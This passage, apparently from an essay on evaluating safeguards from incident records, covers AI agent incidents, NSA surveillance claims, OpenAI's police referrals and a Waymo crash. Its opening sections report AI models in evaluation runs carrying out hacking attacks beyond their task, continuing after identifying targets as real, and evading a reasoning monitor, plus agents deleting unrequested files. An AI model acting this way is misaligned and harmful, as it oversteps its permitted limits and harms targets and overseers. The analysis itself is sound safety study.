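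But even a full search can miss incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a set of relevant runs that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

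We cannot update the rate by dividing seven by 141,006, because the seventh run was not one of those 141,006 runs. Dividing by 481 million would give a misleadingly low rate of 1.5 per 100 million, because many of those transcripts came from tasks unrelated to hacking and so offered little opportunity for a break-in. None of these figures applies to ordinary use either, because the tested models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

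### What a failure can teach about a safeguard

Incidents are most useful for finding out which control failed and whether another would have worked. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of the first three incidents. The cybersecurity filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three, and the filters built into its coding product would have blocked two. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, missed the most worrying case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated.

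That miss exposes a gap, but the successes are harder to interpret. Three incidents provide little evidence of how often a filter would catch a different kind of attack, or how much harmless work it would block. A model blocked by a filter may also try another route, which a replay of the original run would not show.

Rerunning an incident can also correct a mistaken success story. In July, Anthropic noted that its newest model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, and found this somewhat encouraging. For the September assessment, Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the record, and in most of the new runs it continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the restraint it saw in July may have been luck.

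Researchers can turn an incident into a test and run it many times to measure how often a model acts harmfully. Anthropic built a simulation based on its most serious incident, and the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is much better evidence of improvement than the July anecdote, although before doing anything harmful, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

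Incident records can also show what existing tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a benchmark that measures whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. All 1,054 of its test cases involve an attacker. The registry contains 92 failures without any attacker, such as an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete, and 87 of them caused real harm. A safeguard could therefore score perfectly on InjecAgent without preventing any of these failures. Test designers can use the comparison to decide what to add, but not to estimate how common such failures are.

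*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader claim about children. It classifies 1,331 publicly reported incidents, 86% of them from the OECD monitor, by the failure most directly involved.

| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour | 196 | 15% |
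| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

They conclude that testing models is not enough to anticipate the most commonly reported harms. In one case, students at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The girls in the pictures did not use the app, so checking users' ages would not have protected them.

The conclusion is plausible, but Jiao and colleagues did not check how the systems in their incidents had scored on any benchmark. Their figures would also look like this if testing worked well, because developers would catch most faulty models before release and the news would mainly report failures that the tests don't detect.

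Assigning each incident to one category also hides contributing causes. When a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues count this as a failure of the model, but they call the model's error ordinary and blame the severity on what people did after the alert. Two coders independently classified 150 of the incidents, and their agreement on the type of failure was 0.67 on a measure similar to kappa. That is far better than chance, but low enough that the team treats these results as provisional.

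### Did the new rule work?

Some researchers check whether the number of incidents changes after a safeguard is introduced. Abraham and colleagues did this with 296 deepfake incidents, adjusting the monthly counts for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software because nobody knows how many deepfakes people make. The adjusted figure fell sharply after TikTok introduced a policy on deepfakes in August 2020. After broader measures, such as the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety, it did not fall, and in some cases it rose.

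They infer that rules work when a platform can enforce them, but fail when they have to reach anonymous users. The data are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. The database contained almost no deepfake incidents before 2023, so a few missing news stories could look like a large fall in 2020. Deepfakes also circulate outside TikTok, and there was no similar platform without a policy to compare it with.

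The obvious explanation for the rise in deepfakes after the Bletchley Declaration, one of the apparent failures, is that the technology was spreading at the time. Hardly anyone would conclude that the declaration caused the rise. A reader who accepts that other factors were at work in 2023 should allow for the same in 2020.

### Controls that hold leave few records

Kumar and colleagues warn against using their registry to judge safeguards, because "controls that hold are seldom reported". Of the 487 records, 390 contain no information about what any control did. Even if controls failed in nine out of ten of the remaining 97, they might still have stopped thousands of attempts that nobody recorded.

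One of their comparisons could easily mislead a reader into thinking that asking for approval prevents most of the harm. A common safeguard is to require an agent to get a person's approval before it does anything important. Among the registry's records of generative AI agents taking action, real harm occurred in 8% of those with an approval step and 54% of those in which the agent was fully autonomous.

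But 23 of the 25 records with an approval step came from security researchers, who usually stop before anyone gets hurt. More than half of the records for fully autonomous agents were real attacks or accidents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for this difference, the shares were 41% with an approval step and 45% with full autonomy. These figures are shaky because they depend on a handful of real events involving approval steps. Approval might still prevent a great deal of harm, but the registry can't show it, because when a person refuses a dangerous request, there is usually nothing to report.

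The overall share of records with real harm is almost as fragile. It is 24% among the 336 records of generative agents taking action, but 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records. One security researcher's site supplied 75 of the 336, and the share would be considerably higher without them.

### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reporting could weaken some of these filters, but the main laws cover only a small part of the problem. The EU AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but not near misses, involving systems it classes as high-risk and the most capable general-purpose models. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, Sidhu and colleagues give reporting deadlines of two days for infrastructure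 disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

California's SB 53 applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models. They have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) that leads to death or injury;
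- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Only the last of these can cover an event in which nobody has yet come to harm. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition.

California's law is in force as of December 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, the duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them, many until as late as December 2027.

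None of the three laws requires companies to report how many uses or users their incidents came from, whereas California requires self-driving car companies to report miles driven. The EU Act requires companies to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues note that it prescribes no method for analysing the results. None of the laws requires companies to publish their incident reports. Anthropic's four incidents do not seem to fit any of California's categories, since the company reported no injuries and found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions. Outsiders know about these incidents and the 141,006 runs because the company chose to disclose them.

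### What hospitals learned from counting reports

Hospitals have collected incident reports for decades, and their experience suggests that more reporting alone would not produce a measure of safety. In 2012 US government inspectors compared harms that reviewers had found in patients' medical records with the hospitals' own incident reports. The hospitals' systems had captured only about 14% of those harms, often because staff did not think of the event as something to report.

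The Canadian physician Kaveh Shojania has argued since 2008 that incident reports cannot measure how safe a hospital is, because they cover a small and unrepresentative share of what goes wrong. A rising count may even be good news. Suppose a hospital harms 100 patients a year and its staff report 14 of the cases. After a campaign for openness, the harms fall to 80 and staff report 28% of them, or about 22. Reports have risen by more than half, although the hospital harms fewer patients. A manager whose bonus depends on fewer reports would therefore have a reason to discourage reporting.

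In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who studies safety in organisations, blames part of the problem on how health care copied aviation. Hospitals adopted the reporting forms and began to count reports, but put much less effort into investigating what the reports revealed. Aviation never relied on the number of reports. Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA, which runs a confidential reporting scheme for American pilots, says its reports cannot show how often a problem occurs. A single report can still be very valuable if it leads someone to find and replace a confusing runway sign.

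Some hospitals measure harm by regularly drawing a random sample of patient records, whether or not anybody complained. Nurses look for warning signs, such as an antidote to an overdose or an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and then read further to see whether the patient was harmed. They miss some cases and disagree about others, but they know how many records they reviewed, so they can calculate a rate. A ward also can't improve its figures by failing to report harm.

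## Claims that monitoring stopped an attack

A nurse can usually tell from a randomly chosen patient's record whether the hospital harmed that patient, but there are no comparable records of attacks that never took place. People who run a monitoring programme therefore tend to defend it by listing plots they say it stopped. The best-known such list came from the US government in 2013, and outsiders were later able to check part of it.

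### How 54 cases became 54 thwarted attacks

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records listed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Two weeks later President Obama said that NSA surveillance had averted "at least 50 threats", a figure that soon rose to 54.

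ProPublica's *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traced how the claim grew. In a declassified chart, the NSA said only that intelligence had contributed to the government's understanding of terrorism on 54 occasions and "in many cases" had enabled the disruption of potential attacks. But a slide at a talk by the agency's director, Keith Alexander, read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED". The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee told Congress that surveillance had stopped attacks 54 times, and another congressman placed all 54 plots in the United States.

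At a Senate hearing that October, Alexander agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had any connection to the United States. The figure also combined cases from two programmes, one that collected phone records and one that collected the internet communications of foreigners abroad. The NSA's deputy director had told senators that the phone records contributed to 12 of the cases, according to the Associated Press (2013). At the October hearing, Alexander said the phone records had foiled one or perhaps two plots, according to The Washington Times (2013).

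### Checking the twelve cases

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the US government, examined all 12 cases with access to classified material. For each one it asked what the phone records had contributed, and whether investigators could have got the same result in a more targeted way, such as by asking a phone company for one suspect's records. The second question is about the counterfactual. The Board sorted the contributions into seven kinds:

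| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a known suspect or plot abroad had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent inquiry | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect was in the United States | 0 |
| Uncovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

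(The numbers add up to more than 12 because some cases belong to more than one kind.)

The Board's chairman, David Medine, told a committee of Congress that the Board had found no threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation" (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014).

The 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway shows how the Board reasoned. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted emails asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI traced them to Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. Officers had questioned an imam there about Zazi, and when the imam told him, Zazi flew home. He later said that he and his associates had given up the plan because they knew the government was watching. His account is the kind of evidence that can establish what ended a plot,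 and it points to the investigation that began with the emails. The phone records supplied only an unknown number for a plotter the FBI already knew about.

Surveillance therefore probably did help stop an attack on the subway, but not through the programme that officials were using the case to defend.

The strongest case for the phone records was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cab driver who sent $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. In 2007 the NSA noticed an indirect link between his number and one in Somalia. The FBI opened an inquiry, and a jury convicted him and three others in 2013. But nobody accused them of planning an attack. The FBI had also investigated Moalin before, and his number was already connected to other open inquiries, so the Board thought agents might well have found him anyway.

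The NSA chose these 12 cases as successes, so the selection favoured the programme. The Board still found no attack that the programme had stopped, which is fairly strong evidence that it had accomplished little so far. This isn't proof, because nobody could rerun the investigations without the phone records, so the Board had to judge what ordinary requests to phone companies would have produced.

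### Counting how investigations began

*Do NSA’s Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*, from the Washington think tank New America, examined the cases of 225 people charged with terrorism in the United States since September 11, 2001, to find out what had first led investigators to them. All had some link to al-Qaeda or its ideology.

Most of the cases began with an informant, a tip from the community or some other traditional method. The phone records played an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four people. The foreign internet programme played a role in 4.4%, and NSA surveillance of an unknown type in another 1.3%.

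This method measures successes against a known total, and no official picked the cases to make a point. However, public records did not reveal what had started the investigations of 62 people, or 28% of the total. If the phone records had secretly started all of those investigations, their share would rise from 1.8% to 29%. That is very unlikely (an informant was involved in 23 of the 62), but it shows how much the result depends on what the government made public. New America also counted only people whom American prosecutors charged, so it left out most plots abroad and any plot that ended without charges.

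A tip can also start an investigation without being necessary to it, since another tip might have arrived a week later. A tool that never starts an investigation could still lead agents to a bomb. New America found that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before monitoring Moalin's calls, which undercuts the argument that the phone records were valuable for their speed.

The two studies have different weaknesses but agree about the phone records. Neither concluded that all NSA surveillance was ineffective. Alexander said the foreign internet programme had supplied the first tip in about half of the 54 cases. The Board took a much more favourable view of that programme when it reviewed it later in 2014.

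### Value that has not shown itself yet

A spokeswoman for the House Intelligence Committee defended the figure, telling ProPublica that in all 54 cases the programmes had stopped real plots or led to terrorists being jailed before they could plot further, and that "these people intended to kill". But some people who intend to kill never try, so even if she was right about their intent, the programmes may not have prevented an attack in every case.

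Two of the Board's five members dissented. Elisebeth Collins Cook disagreed with the analysis of how effective the programme was, according to Rappler. Rachel Brand argued that a preventive programme should not have to show that it had already stopped an unknown plot. She thought its main benefit was that the records would be immediately available when the next big plot came, when a few hours might be decisive.

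Brand has a point about rare events. Suppose the phone records would stop one major attack every 20 years on average. The chance of seeing no success in the first seven years would be about 70%, so seven years without one is weak evidence against such a programme. But this defence would apply equally to a useless programme. The Board compared this defence to arguing for keeping a burglar alarm that no burglar has set off yet, and noted that the phone records had given no warning of three attempted attacks: the subway plot, the bomb on an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 and the car bomb in Times Square.

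When the evidence can't settle whether a safeguard works, the decision to keep it depends largely on who has the burden of proof. Medine cited the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks, which wanted the government to show that a power "actually materially enhances security" before keeping it. That standard seems right for a programme that collects the calls of nearly everyone, but it would be too strict for a cheap measure that intrudes on nobody.

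Officials also cited the government's failure to find Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, before the attacks. In early 2000 the NSA listened to his calls with an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without knowing that he was calling from San Diego. Officials said, and Brand agreed, that with the phone records the government might have found him in time. The Board replied that the government could have asked phone companies for records of calls to that one Yemeni number, and that the CIA already knew al-Mihdhar had an American visa but had not told the FBI.

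They were comparing the database with different alternatives. It might have made a great difference compared with doing nothing about the calls, but very little compared with requesting the records for one number.

### Four kinds of case

The same checks apply to OpenAI's statement that its police referrals are disrupting violent plots. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company makes these referrals. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained reviewers read them in context. Reviewers pass the most worrying cases on for a more detailed investigation, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

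The best-known cases can be sorted by whether OpenAI made a referral and whether an attack followed.

| | No known attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Referred** | Florida, Brazil, Tennessee | Unknown, because OpenAI has not published the outcomes of its referrals |
| **Not referred** | Texas teenager | Tumbler Ridge |

*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes the Florida case. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports centre and shoot her if she rejected him. OpenAI reported this to the FBI, which told local investigators, who arrested him. No attack is known to have occurred. He pleaded guilty, and the judge gave him eight years' probation. bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину* adds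 that the court barred him from contacting her or owning a gun.

The deadline and the detailed plan suggest that he was far more dangerous than most people who fantasise about violence. He told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said he owned no guns. The discrepancy matters because the probability of necessity depends mostly on how great the danger already was. He also said he had sent her pictures of guns. If he did, the referral may have helped to end a harm that was already happening, a benefit we can recognise without guessing whether there would have been a murder.

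In the Brazilian case, police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that OpenAI's information reached Brazil's Ministry of Justice through the FBI. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because a remark that looks like a plan on its own may read differently as part of a story the chatbot was helping to write.

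The third referral concerned a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. Mint does not mention an attack by the student, but no public evidence shows how close the student was to carrying one out.

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's account eight months earlier over descriptions of gun violence but had not referred the case to police. This proves that the company's process could miss someone who went on to kill, but not that a referral would have prevented the killings.

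Local police already knew about Van Rootselaar. According to SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026), they had visited the family home over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns. One more warning might have changed nothing, or the messages might have persuaded officers to keep the guns away for longer. Investigators could narrow this down by finding out when the guns were returned, who decided to return them, and how the same police force had handled similar tips. They would also need the messages, which OpenAI had not published.

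OpenAI didn't report the Texas teenager, and no attack is known to have followed. The case shows that very alarming messages don't always lead to an attack, but not how often they do. To estimate that, we would need to know what happened to all the users whom OpenAI considered reporting and didn't.

The public almost never learns of cases in which a company decides against a referral and nothing happens, because nobody outside the company has any reason to ask. After an attack, by contrast, police, journalists and lawyers go through the attacker's history, and an arrest usually leaves a court record. The teenager's case is public only because employees told reporters about him. In Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), threat-assessment specialists say that dangerous cases involving chatbots are becoming more common out of public view, but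 nobody can calculate a rate from confidential cases that a few specialists remember.

If a company referred a user to the police and the user still carried out an attack, the case would prove that a referral can fail. It might also show why, for example because the warning reached the wrong police force. A very good scheme could still have a handful of these failures, because it would refer dangerous people and the police won't stop all of them. If no attack followed any of several hundred referrals, the police may have been extremely effective, or hardly any of the referred users may have been dangerous.

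The bottom row also includes users whom no system flagged. An American soldier used ChatGPT to plan how to blow up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, and nobody at OpenAI checked his logs until afterwards. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that a British public inquiry reviewed a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases in which attackers used AI, involving eleven models. OpenAI's Brian Fishman told the inquiry that the number of cases on the list was not surprising, because ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot. He may be right, but testing his explanation requires user counts for each model.

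### One case and a change of policy

At a meeting in the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff went through about ten cases to decide when the company should call the police. The company was then making roughly 15 to 30 referrals a year, and its investigators wanted it to make many more. In the third quarter of 2026 it made more than 200, which is a rate of over 800 a year and at least about 27 times the earlier rate.

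Tumbler Ridge was clearly a large part of the reason. Canadian ministers called OpenAI in, the victims' families sued, and chief executive Sam Altman apologised. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the ministers promising direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular reviews of the automated systems' sensitivity. But the change had begun before the shooting. In the same letter, sent 16 days after it, she wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" and made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time.

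The letter also states that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer Van Rootselaar's account. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone who revises a rule after a disaster can make sure it would have caught that case. The harder test is how many other accounts the new rule catches and what those users would have done.

A 27-fold rise in referrals also does not mean that 27 times as many attacks were prevented. More people may be using ChatGPT, and the automated systems may be finding more of the dangerous conversations. To the extent that looser criteria explain the rise, the additional users are people the company would previously have judged too unlikely to attack, so they are probably less dangerous on average than those it already reported.

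OpenAI's October post did not include the figures that would help answer this question. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no earlier quarter for comparison and did not say which countries received the referrals, how many involved a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest or charge. To support its claim about disrupting plots, OpenAI linked to a story about the Brazilian farmer and to a Florida television station's report on a cyberstalking case, probably the financial analyst's. As with the NSA's list, "plots" may be too broad a word, since an angry man threatening one woman differs from a group preparing a massacre.

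OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but has not committed to any particular statistic. More examples would add little compared with knowing how many users the company considered reporting, how many it reported, and what police found in every case, including those where they found nothing.

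### How readily should a company call the police?

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks police, not company executives, should decide whether a threat is credible. According to SFist, he suggests that AI companies file suspicious activity reports with federal investigators, as banks do. He also suspects OpenAI has held back from reporting because each report reveals something about how its product might be making violence worse. Ryan Calo, a law professor, makes a comparison with therapists, who have a duty to warn when they know a patient will hurt someone.

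Tumbler Ridge suggests another argument for referring more cases to the police. OpenAI had the messages and the police knew about the guns, but neither knew what the other did. A message that looks like fantasy to a reviewer may look more serious to an officer who recently took a rifle from the sender's home.

OpenAI's legal team argued the opposite in the 2025 meeting, echoing views that Altman had reportedly expressed inside the company. The team wanted more privacy for users, and the company worried that unannounced police visits would cause distress. OpenAI has also said it doesn't want to escalate when people are only fantasising or are talking to ChatGPT as they would to a therapist. People who fear a visit may stop confiding in anyone, including a chatbot that might have urged them to get help. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a similar worry about the phone records,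 and expected people doing sensitive but lawful work to make fewer calls or hide them.

These harms are hard to weigh against attacks because they rarely become public. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits, but a teenager whom the police frightened for no good reason will probably tell very few people. A company that responds mainly to lawsuits and headlines is therefore likely to report too many users once an attack has embarrassed it, even if it reported too few before.

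Alerting parents is an alternative to calling the police. Constantin reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's receive an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. The Board's second question applies here too. If an alert to the parents would have had the same effect, the referral added only the distress of a police visit.

### What share of referrals would be right?

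Even very accurate monitoring produces many false alarms when what it looks for is rare. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom are planning an attack. Automated systems flag 50 of the 100, along with 10,000 users who are planning nothing. Human reviewers then refer 40 of the planners and 100 of the other flagged users to the police.

| Stage | Planning an attack | Not planning one | Share planning one |
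|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Referred | 40 | 100 | 29% |

The automated systems wrongly flag only one harmless user in 100,000, and the reviewers clear 99% of these wrongly flagged users. Yet 71% of the referrals concern people who are not planning an attack, and the company misses 60 of the 100 users who are. If only ten users were planning attacks and the monitoring were just as accurate, about 4% of the referrals would concern actual planners.

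Suppose an attack by one of the 60 leads the company to loosen its criteria, and it then refers five more planners and 500 more harmless users. It catches 45 planners instead of 40, but the share of referrals that are correct drops from 29% to 7%. Of the additional referrals, 1% are correct. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what happens during a needless police visit and on what the officers would otherwise have been doing.

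Not everyone who plans an attack carries it out. Suppose that ten of the original 40 planners would have attacked, and that police visits stop six of them. Suppose too that visits provoke 1% of the other 130 people, or about one person, to attack. The referrals then prevent a net total of about five attacks, which most people would consider an excellent result for 140 visits.

If only two of the 40 would have attacked, the same visits would stop about 1.2 attacks and provoke about 1.4, so the scheme would do slightly more harm than good. But its record would look better, because only about two of the 140 referrals would end in an attack, compared with about five in the first version. A company with no idea what the users would have done if nobody had reported them could easily mistake the harmful scheme for the more successful one.

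### When the user goes elsewhere

Monitoring can also stop a person from using one tool without stopping the harm. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report on malicious uses of its models. ChatGPT refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, but the user apparently went ahead with other AI models, an example of displacement.

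OpenAI could see more than the refusal because the same user also asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Without those reports, the refusal would have looked like a success. Most people a chatbot refuses don't come back and describe what they did next.

Displacement can also happen within a single product. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar in June 2025, but O'Leary disclosed that the company later found a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. OpenAI found this account only after the attacker's name became public, so the ban may have seemed effective until then.

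How much a refusal achieves depends partly on how easily the user can get the same help elsewhere. If five other models each refuse a dangerous request 80% of the time, and their refusals are independent, someone who tries all five has a 67% chance of getting an answer from at least one. Models probably tend to refuse the same requests, which would lower that figure, but a user can also rephrase the question, which would raise it.

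A refusal may be useful even if the user goes elsewhere. The next model may give worse advice, and the delay may give the user time to reconsider. To find out how often people give up their plans, researchers would have to track them after a refusal, as some have done with people whom police stopped from killing themselves.

A police referral is less vulnerable to this displacement than a refusal or a ban, because officers can visit a person no matter which chatbot he uses next. But the measures can interfere with each other. When OpenAI pauses the account of a user who keeps returning to the subject of violence, he may switch to a model on his own computer, where no company reads his messages or can refer him to the police.

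## Self-driving cars: a single crash set against millions of miles

An engineer can calculate fairly well how fast a car would have been going if its driver had braked a moment later, which nobody can do for how an angry man would have behaved if the police had stayed away. Self-driving cars also record how far they drive, so people can judge them by their crash rates as well as by single crashes. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has used both kinds of evidence in its arguments.

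### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, then turned left and continued at 17 mph with nobody inside. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, ran between it and the large SUV in front, and came out into the Waymo's path. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government.

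Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* adds that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, and Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

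The NTSB's March 2026 report confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no impact speed or probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a separate investigation. NHTSA is examining whether the car used "appropriate caution" (*ODI Resume*, 2026) so close to a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby, which is a different question from how well the car braked.

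### Where the 14 mph comes from

The model is presumably the one that *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) uses to test Waymo's software. It represents a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger.

The first step is to decide when the driver's reaction time begins. In a laboratory it begins when a light comes on, but traffic seldom gives such a clear signal. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, by Engström, Liu and colleagues, therefore measures reaction time from when the driver first sees something surprising. In Santa Monica, that might be the first glimpse of a child beyond the SUV's bumper. The surprise then builds until it is clear that she is running into the road. The faster it builds, the faster the modelled driver responds, following a line fitted to data on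 real drivers who had their eyes on the road.

The model then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best. A real driver would have to choose one without knowing how it would end. Kusano and colleagues say that no real population of drivers performs this well, since everybody looks away from the road sometimes. The model is a demanding benchmark for Waymo's car, because it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the responding driver in reconstructions of fatal crashes.

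Waymo's statement does not give the calculation, but the three speeds are enough to estimate how much later the human started braking. If the car and the human both brake in a straight line, and hard braking on a dry road slows a car by about 18 mph every second, then slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes 3.2 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2 metres. The human must therefore have started braking about two metres after the car did, or about a quarter of a second later at 17 mph.

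A quarter of a second is a believable advantage for a computer, but it is so small that the result depends on exactly when the modeller thinks the surprise began. If the modeller had started timing the human's response a quarter of a second earlier, the model would have shown no difference between the human and the car. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying the model to some situations takes expert judgement.

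### Would a careful driver have been doing 17 mph?

Waymo's comparison has the human driver start at the same speed as the car. The table applies the same arithmetic to different starting speeds, assuming that the child appears at the same distance each time and that the human takes between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds to start braking.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
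| Waymo car | 17 mph | under 6 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| Attentive human | 17 mph | 14 mph (Waymo's figure) |
| Attentive human | 25 mph | 25 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | 5 to 10 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | no impact |
| Waymo car | 15 mph | no impact |

A human driving at 25 mph, the speed limit at that spot, would have reached the girl before starting to brake. But an attentive human driving at 12 mph would have stopped in time, and so would the Waymo at 15 mph. A slower car would also have given her longer to get out of the way. Starting 2 mph slower would have helped her more than the Waymo's faster reaction did, because the reaction only made the impact less severe.

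Fifteen mph is a natural speed to test because the crash happened about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph school zone. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the Waymo's speed inside the school zone. NHTSA's investigation covers whether Waymo's cars obey posted limits near schools.

The model can't be used to determine the right starting speed, because Kusano and colleagues built it to test how a car responds to somebody else's surprising move, not how cautiously the car was driving beforehand. A parent who knows the street might have crept past the queue, while another driver might have been late for work and doing 30. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco initiative on autonomous vehicles, points out that Waymos obey the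 speed limit while many people in school zones do not. We would learn more about this crash by measuring how fast people drive along that block at 8:30 on a school morning than by doing further work on reaction times.

I think Waymo's narrower claim, that the car braked sooner than most people would have once the girl appeared, is probably right. Whether she was better off with a Waymo in the street than with a human driver depends on who that driver would have been.

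### What the crash rates show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety page, the company compares their crash rates with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The ranges below are calculated from the numbers of crashes and account only for chance.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
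|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The first row has the widest range because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Waymo had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with a predicted 93. The Santa Monica crash is presumably one of the seven.

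The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, against 404 expected, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected. A self-driving car has less control over crashes in which another driver hits it.

These results continue a series of peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. In the first, after 7.1 million miles, the rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate. In the second, after 56.7 million miles, the researchers divided the crashes into eleven types and also found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

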